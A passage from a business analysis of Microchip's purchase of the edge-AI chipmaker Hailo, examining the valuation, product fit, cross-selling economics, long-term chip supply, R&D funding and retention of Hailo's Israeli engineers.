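The count is weak evidence, though. In January, Jon Peddie Research reported that 17 companies had filed for stock market listings, but in September it reported 14. A running total can't fall, so the definition must have changed. In between, the firm was tracking 151 companies, according to GfxSpeak's *JPR releases Q2’26 AIP Quarterly Update report*. The acquisitions also range from successes like Kinara's to rescues like Hailo's.

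Few closures don't mean that most of the companies are healthy, because a start-up can live on investors' money for years. Hailo itself still counted as an independent survivor in August 2026. The field was crowded from early on. IEEE Computer Society's *Mapping the $85B AI Processor Landscape* dates the peak in new AI chip start-ups to 2018, a year after Hailo's founding, and lists edge AI among the areas where companies were making the most effort. GfxSpeak's *Now there’s more to JPR’s AI processors research* forecasts that more companies will be sold or close, particularly those that have announced nothing recently.

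Peddie also counts the companies in Hailo's own part of the market. Two of the five, Kinara and Hailo, stopped being independent within eleven months, leaving three. Five companies are too few to establish a rate, but this count is more relevant to Hailo than one that includes Nvidia and makers of data-centre chips.

### Whether the valuation made the sale look worse

CTech argues that Hailo fell into a "funded growth trap". When money is plentiful, investors pay for expected growth, and a start-up can reach a valuation far above what its business is worth. If the business can't grow enough to justify that valuation, even a reasonable sale price looks like a collapse. CTech compares Hailo with StreamElements, an Israeli company that made software for live streamers. The two businesses had almost nothing in common except how they had raised their money, but Razer bought StreamElements at about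 the same time, also for much less than investors had put into it.

Two failed companies can't establish a pattern, but Kinara strengthens the argument. It sold for $307 million, which was a success because its investors had put in so little. If Microchip had paid the same for Hailo, the price would have been 74% below Hailo's 2024 valuation, and the press would surely have called it a disaster.

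A high valuation can also harm a company by making it harder to sell. NXP announced the Kinara deal ten months after investors valued Hailo at $1.2 billion. Hailo's shareholders would have found a similar offer hard to accept then, even though it would have been far better than what they eventually got. There is no public evidence that anyone made such an offer.

But the valuation doesn't explain the low price. A buyer cares about what the chips, customers and engineers are worth, not what earlier investors paid for their shares. Even at $90 million, the top of the reported range, Hailo sold for less than a third of Kinara's $307 million. Under the simple repayment terms assumed earlier, a sale at Kinara's price would have returned Hailo's investors about 87 cents per dollar invested, compared with 23 cents at $90 million.

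## Whether the purchase makes sense for Microchip

At the price the press reported, Microchip probably paid less for Hailo than it would have spent developing similar chips itself, which makes the purchase a reasonable bet. To profit from it, Microchip has to sell far more of the chips than Hailo did and pay for a new generation before the current one is out of date. It has the customers and the money to do both. Its earlier acquisitions suggest that it will keep selling Hailo's products for a long time, but they are weaker evidence of whether it will develop new ones.

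### The gap in Microchip's range

Microchip already sold edge AI products, mostly for less demanding tasks. In February, Microchip (2026) introduced ready-made AI software for its microcontrollers and microprocessors. The software detects dangerous electrical arcs, monitors the condition of machines, recognises faces and listens for spoken commands. Checking an electrical signal for arcs takes a tiny fraction of the arithmetic needed to follow everyone in a video stream. For heavier vision work, Microchip offered its FPGAs, but these reconfigurable chips generally need more silicon and power than fixed circuits doing the same arithmetic.

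Hailo's accelerators fill that gap, and the Hailo-15 adds image correction and video encoding. Mark Reiten, the executive who set out Microchip's edge AI plans in February, said in the company's July announcement that the purchase "accelerates Microchip's expansion into high-performance edge AI processing".

Microchip's chief executive, Steve Sanghi, said of Hailo on the August earnings call, "Its revenue is small, but its products are outstanding." Sanghi estimated that Microchip would have needed about four years to develop such products and another year to market them and collect design wins.

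If that work had taken 100 engineers four years at $250,000 a year each, it would have cost $100 million before any payment to a factory, which is more than the top of the reported price range. Sanghi was defending a purchase and had reason to make the saving sound large, but even with half the engineers and half the time, the work would have cost $25 million and left Microchip without a product until 2028.

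The five years measure Hailo's lead over Microchip's own plans, not its lead over competitors. A chip that Microchip started designing in 2026 would have come out in about 2030, when the Hailo-8 will be eleven years old. Most of the head start will be gone by then unless Microchip develops a successor.

### Selling the chips to Microchip's customers

Sanghi expects Hailo's revenue to grow quickly once Microchip's sales force is selling the chips. For example, many network security cameras get their electricity through the network cable, and Microchip sells the power chips for that, as well as network chips and chips that store encryption keys. A salesperson who already visits a camera maker to discuss those parts can now offer a Hailo-15 too.

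To be worthwhile, the purchase must bring in sales that are large for Hailo but small for Microchip. Microchip's long-term target is to keep 65% of its revenue after manufacturing costs.

- On a $40 chip, 65% is $26.
- Hailo's 110 employees, at $250,000 each, cost $27.5 million a year.
- Covering that cost takes about 1.06 million chips a year, roughly 15 times Hailo's average of 70,000.
- Those chips would bring in about $42 million, or 0.7% of Microchip's sales at the June quarter's rate.

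If the chips cost $20 to make, as the previous section assumed, Microchip would have to sell nearly 1.4 million a year. It could sell either number, since it has more than 100,000 customers. If 1% of them each bought 1,000 Hailo chips a year, that would be a million chips.

Selling to many new customers would be difficult because they need much more help from the seller with an AI chip than with a voltage regulator. Each would have its own networks to compile, unsupported operations to replace and accuracy to recheck, so the support work would grow with the number of customers. Distributors can do some of this work, but few of them employ many people who understand neural networks.

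Hailo was also already getting wider distribution without Microchip. Evertiq's *Farnell partners with Hailo to accelerate edge AI innovation* (2026) reported on 22 July, two days before the sale agreement, that the distributor Farnell would sell Hailo's products worldwide. The Farnell deal came too late to show whether a bigger catalogue would have raised sales. Microchip mainly adds its existing relationships with engineers and, probably more important, the assurance that the supplier won't run out of money.

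Peddie thinks Hailo's industrial and automotive customers probably buy other Microchip parts already. That would make the first sales conversations easy, but it would leave fewer new customers for Microchip's other products. Globes reported that most of Hailo's customers were in East Asia, especially China, which casts some doubt on Peddie's view.

Microchip is also in a weaker position than NXP was when it bought Kinara, because NXP sells powerful main processors that device makers can pair with an accelerator. Microchip is best known for microcontrollers, most of which are too small to handle the video that a Hailo-8 can analyse. Many customers will therefore keep buying the main processor from a competitor, which may offer an NPU on the same chip.

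### VectorBlox, Neuronix and MPLAB

Peddie's main doubt is how well Hailo's technology fits with Microchip's. Before Hailo, Microchip had bought two AI software businesses, VectorBlox in 2019 and Neuronix in 2024, and Peddie sees a plausible link to Hailo only for Neuronix.

VectorBlox lets a customer run a neural network on Microchip's PolarFire FPGAs without designing circuits. The customer loads a ready-made accelerator design into the FPGA, and the VectorBlox software compiles the network for that design. Hailo's compiler does a similar job for a completely different chip, so neither program is much use to the other's customers.

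Neuronix makes networks smaller. Many weights in a trained network are so close to zero that a developer can set them to exactly zero with little loss of accuracy. A chip that can recognise those weights can skip multiplying by them, because the result is always zero. If half the weights are zero, the chip can skip up to half the multiplications. When Microchip bought Neuronix, it planned to use this method to run image-recognition networks on smaller, cheaper FPGAs (Microchip, 2024).

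Peddie's argument that smaller networks benefit any chip, including Hailo's, is only partly true. A Hailo chip saves time on a zero weight only if its circuits can skip it. But a smaller network is more likely to fit in the Hailo-8's memory. Removing about 40% of ResNet-101's weights would shrink it to the size of ResNet-50, which the Hailo-8 ran almost seven times as fast as ResNet-101.

Scattered zeros wouldn't be enough for this, because the chip would still have to store them or record where the remaining weights belong. Neuronix's engineers would have to remove whole groups of weights, which usually reduces accuracy more than removing scattered ones. The same approach could in principle speed up language models on the Hailo-10H, where halving the data read for each token would double the ceiling of 23 tokens a second. But Neuronix developed its method for images, so applying it to language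 models would be new research.

The Neuronix purchase also shows how long such combinations take. Microchip bought the company in April 2024 and built Neuronix's compression method into VectorBlox 3.0 in July 2026, 27 months later (Microchip, 2026). At that pace, the first product to combine Hailo's technology with Microchip's would appear in December 2028. It could take longer, because VectorBlox and Neuronix were both software for the same FPGAs, which should have made them easier to combine than two different kinds of chip.

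VectorBlox and Hailo will sometimes compete, for example in factory cameras that check parts. But Microchip has good reason to keep both. PolarFire FPGAs resist the errors that radiation causes in space, and the Italian company Planetek runs VectorBlox on them aboard a satellite to analyse pictures of the Earth. A maker of shop cameras doesn't need that protection and would do better with a Hailo chip.

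MPLAB is the set of programs that engineers use to write software for Microchip's microcontrollers. Someone building a robot with a Microchip motor controller and a Hailo accelerator would use MPLAB for the controller and Hailo's compiler for the accelerator, as before the purchase. Peddie is right that there is no obvious connection between the two tools. This won't put off existing Hailo customers, who are used to working with two sets of tools, but it gives new customers little reason to pair a Hailo chip with a Microchip microcontroller rather than another company's.

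### Keeping old chips in production

Peddie considers Microchip's real strength to be how long it keeps making its chips, which can stay in use in a factory or an aircraft for 10 to 20 years or more.

Suppose a company sells 200 packaging machines a year, each with a Hailo-8 inspecting the packages. If the chip goes out of production, the company has to design a new circuit board, adapt its software and test the machine again. If the redesign costs $500,000 and the company has 1,000 machines left to sell, it adds $500 to the cost of each one, several times the price of the chip. The company also needs old boards to repair machines it has already sold. A careful buyer might reject a better chip from a start-up because of this risk alone.

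Hailo offers customers 7 to 10 years of supply and at least six months' notice before it discontinues a product, according to its *Quality and Reliability* page. Software updates end when the product is discontinued. If the supply period runs from launch, the Hailo-8's ends between May 2026 and May 2029, but a manufacturer that sells a machine for ten years starting in 2027 needs the chip until 2037.

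Microchip could close that gap by building up stock. It told analysts that at the end of June it held enough inventory for 175 days of sales, including 14 days' worth of long-lived products that its outside suppliers could no longer make. Those products made up 8% of an inventory worth $1.047 billion, or about $84 million. Making another 500,000 Hailo accelerators, as many as Hailo sold in seven years, would cost only $7 million to $10 million at $14 to $20 each.

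Supply is less secure in the short term. Sanghi said in August that Microchip had spare room in its own factories but couldn't get everything it wanted from outside factories and packaging companies, partly because AI chips were taking up their capacity. Outside factories make all of Hailo's chips, so the purchase doesn't put Microchip's idle equipment to use. But Microchip is a much bigger buyer than Hailo was and will probably get a better share of the outside capacity available.

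In November Hailo posted a notice to customers about continuing to build with its products, on a website that now has both companies' logos. The notice is only mildly reassuring, like the July promise of support and the continued listing of all three chip families. Microchip couldn't have stopped selling anything within two months of completing the purchase without breaking Hailo's six-month rule.

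Discontinuing a part doesn't always cause problems for customers. Hailo's *End of Life Notification* for the commercial version of the Hailo-8 recommends replacing it with the industrial version, which covers the full range of operating temperatures and performs at least comparably. Customers will have much more reason to worry if Microchip discontinues a whole product family.

### Whether Microchip will pay for a new chip

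Microchip has made about a dozen acquisitions in 20 years. Peddie describes its strategy as growing through acquisitions and cross-selling, with less emphasis on technical fit. Microchip still sells or develops products from every acquisition Peddie lists.

| Company | Bought | What it brought | What Microchip did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micrel | 2015 | Analog chips | Still sells Micrel's power and network chips |
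| Atmel | 2016 | Microcontrollers | Launched new models of Atmel's AVR line beside its own PIC line |
| Microsemi | 2018 | FPGAs, chips for defence and space | Added a PolarFire version with built-in processors |
| VectorBlox | 2019 | AI software for FPGAs | Released version 3.0 in July 2026 |
| Neuronix | 2024 | Network compression | Built it into VectorBlox |

Microchip's record with Atmel and Microsemi is the best evidence that it will develop new chips for a line it has bought. But both were large businesses with many loyal customers, and Atmel had sales of more than $1 billion a year. VectorBlox and Neuronix are closer to Hailo in size and purpose. Microchip has kept investing in them, but in software releases, which cost far less than developing a chip.

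Microchip should be able to afford to develop a new chip. It spends roughly $1 billion a year on research and development. A 16-nanometre design that cost $106 million, the lower estimate in the previous section, would take $35 million a year over three years, or about 3.5% of that budget. In the June quarter, the company generated $479 million in free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment in equipment. Quartr's *Microchip (MCHP) Q1 2027 earnings summary* (2026) puts Microchip's dividends for the quarter at $247 million. The remaining $232 million would have covered the full cost of the chip twice.

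Sanghi has promised the remaining cash to lenders. Microchip's net debt was about $5.2 billion in August, or 2.85 times its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, and Sanghi called it "still too high". A company filing lists debts that mature in February 2027, March 2028, March 2029 and February 2030, so large repayments fall due in the years when Microchip would be developing a new Hailo chip.

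The promise restricts Microchip less than it seems to, because the company pays for research before it counts its free cash. Spending $106 million on a chip would slow the repayments slightly and cost about $5 million a year in extra interest at 5%. Microchip's forecast for the September quarter also included about $15 million more in operating expenses, enough to cover Hailo's payroll of about $7 million a quarter. Microchip planned this increase while cutting expenses from 28.7% of sales to about 27.5%, because sales were rising.

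Competition within Microchip for engineers and managers' attention is a bigger threat. Microchip expects its data-centre sales to rise from $591 million in 2025 to about $1 billion in 2026, and Futurum's *Microchip Q1 FY 2027 Earnings Beat* calls data centres the company's most credible source of growth. Even if Hailo's sales reached $42 million a year, they would equal about 4% of Microchip's data-centre sales. A manager with 50 good chip designers to assign could easily decide that they would earn Microchip more by working on data-centre products.

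A downturn would make this worse, because a new chip with no sales yet is one of the easier things to postpone when a company has to save money. Microchip's quarterly sales had fallen to $970 million by March 2025, and it responded by cutting about 2,000 jobs and closing a factory. Business has since recovered strongly, but Insider Monkey's *Microchip’s Earnings Rebound Meets a Softer Outlook* suggests that the forecast after the September quarter was less encouraging.

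The best use of Hailo's technology may be to put its AI engine inside Microchip's own processors, which would help them compete with chips that have built-in NPUs. Peddie thinks separate products are more likely, given Microchip's record, but doesn't rule out a combined chip. Developing one would take longer than selling the Hailo-8 through more distributors, and existing Hailo customers would still want a successor that works with their current designs.

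Microchip will probably fund at least one more chip based on Hailo's technology, because the cost is small and the purchase would lose most of its value without one. A regular series of new chips is much less certain and depends on how well the current ones sell.

### The people in Israel

Microchip can't develop that chip without Hailo's engineers. In July, Globes's sources expected Danon and most of the staff to stay on, working in what would be Microchip's second Israeli centre. In the sale announcement, Danon discussed Hailo's prospects under Microchip but did not commit to staying.

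Microchip acquired the Israeli business PowerDsine when it bought the American chipmaker Microsemi in 2018. Microsemi had agreed to buy PowerDsine for $245 million in 2006 and completed the purchase in early 2007. Globes, in its history of the existing centre, wrongly dates that purchase to 2018.

The correct dates are more encouraging for Hailo's staff, because they show that the centre has survived almost 20 years under two American owners. PowerDsine specialised in sending electricity through network cables, which is how many security cameras get their power. The basic version of that technology gives a camera about 13 watts, and a Hailo-8 typically needs 2.5 watts. A camera with a Hailo chip, powered through its network cable, is therefore an obvious product for the two Israeli teams to work on together.

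Hailo may have too few people even if everyone stays. It had about 300 employees in January, and fewer than 40% of them remained by July. They have to maintain a compiler and three chip families, help customers and design something new. Microchip can lend them engineers for routine work such as verification, but replacing someone who understands the layout of the Hailo-8 takes years.

These engineers can also easily find other work, since Nvidia, Intel, Apple and Google all design chips in Israel. Their old Hailo share options are probably worthless after a sale at this price. Microchip can offer them shares they can sell. Employees usually receive such shares in instalments over several years, which gives them a reason to stay until the last one. The July announcement listed the loss of key employees among the risks of the deal, though companies routinely include that warning.

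### Signs of success or failure

The clearest sign that the purchase worked would be a new chip that Hailo's team began under Microchip. A product launched in 2027 would be weaker evidence, because Hailo would have done most of the work before the sale. Having no new chip by the end of 2029 would be a bad sign, because Microchip will have had more than three years with a team that already had working designs, and the Hailo-8 will be over ten years old.

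Building Hailo's AI engine into a Microchip processor would be a serious investment, and would show more commitment than selling a circuit board with a Hailo chip beside a Microchip FPGA. Such a board could be ready within months and would show little beyond an interest in selling both chips.

Staff changes may be visible sooner. Job advertisements for chip architects and compiler engineers in Israel would suggest that Microchip is planning a new generation of chips, while advertisements only for sales and support staff would suggest that it intends to sell the current one for as long as it can. If Danon or Avi Baum, the co-founder who has explained the chips' architecture in public, left, it would matter more in the first two years than later, when others have had time to learn their work.

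Hailo's sales will be the hardest to judge from outside. Microchip now publishes its revenue by market every quarter, but Sanghi warned that those percentages could be off by a couple of points. Hailo could sell a million chips a year and still make up only 0.7% of Microchip's revenue, too little to show. Investors will have to rely on the figures executives choose to give, and executives are more likely to share good ones.

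The product statuses in Hailo's catalogue are a more direct indicator for customers. "Active" means the product is in full production. "Not recommended for new designs" means Hailo still makes it for existing customers but offers little or no help to new ones. If the Hailo-8 or Hailo-15 becomes "not recommended for new designs" with no successor on sale, Microchip will have stopped trying to win new business with that chip.
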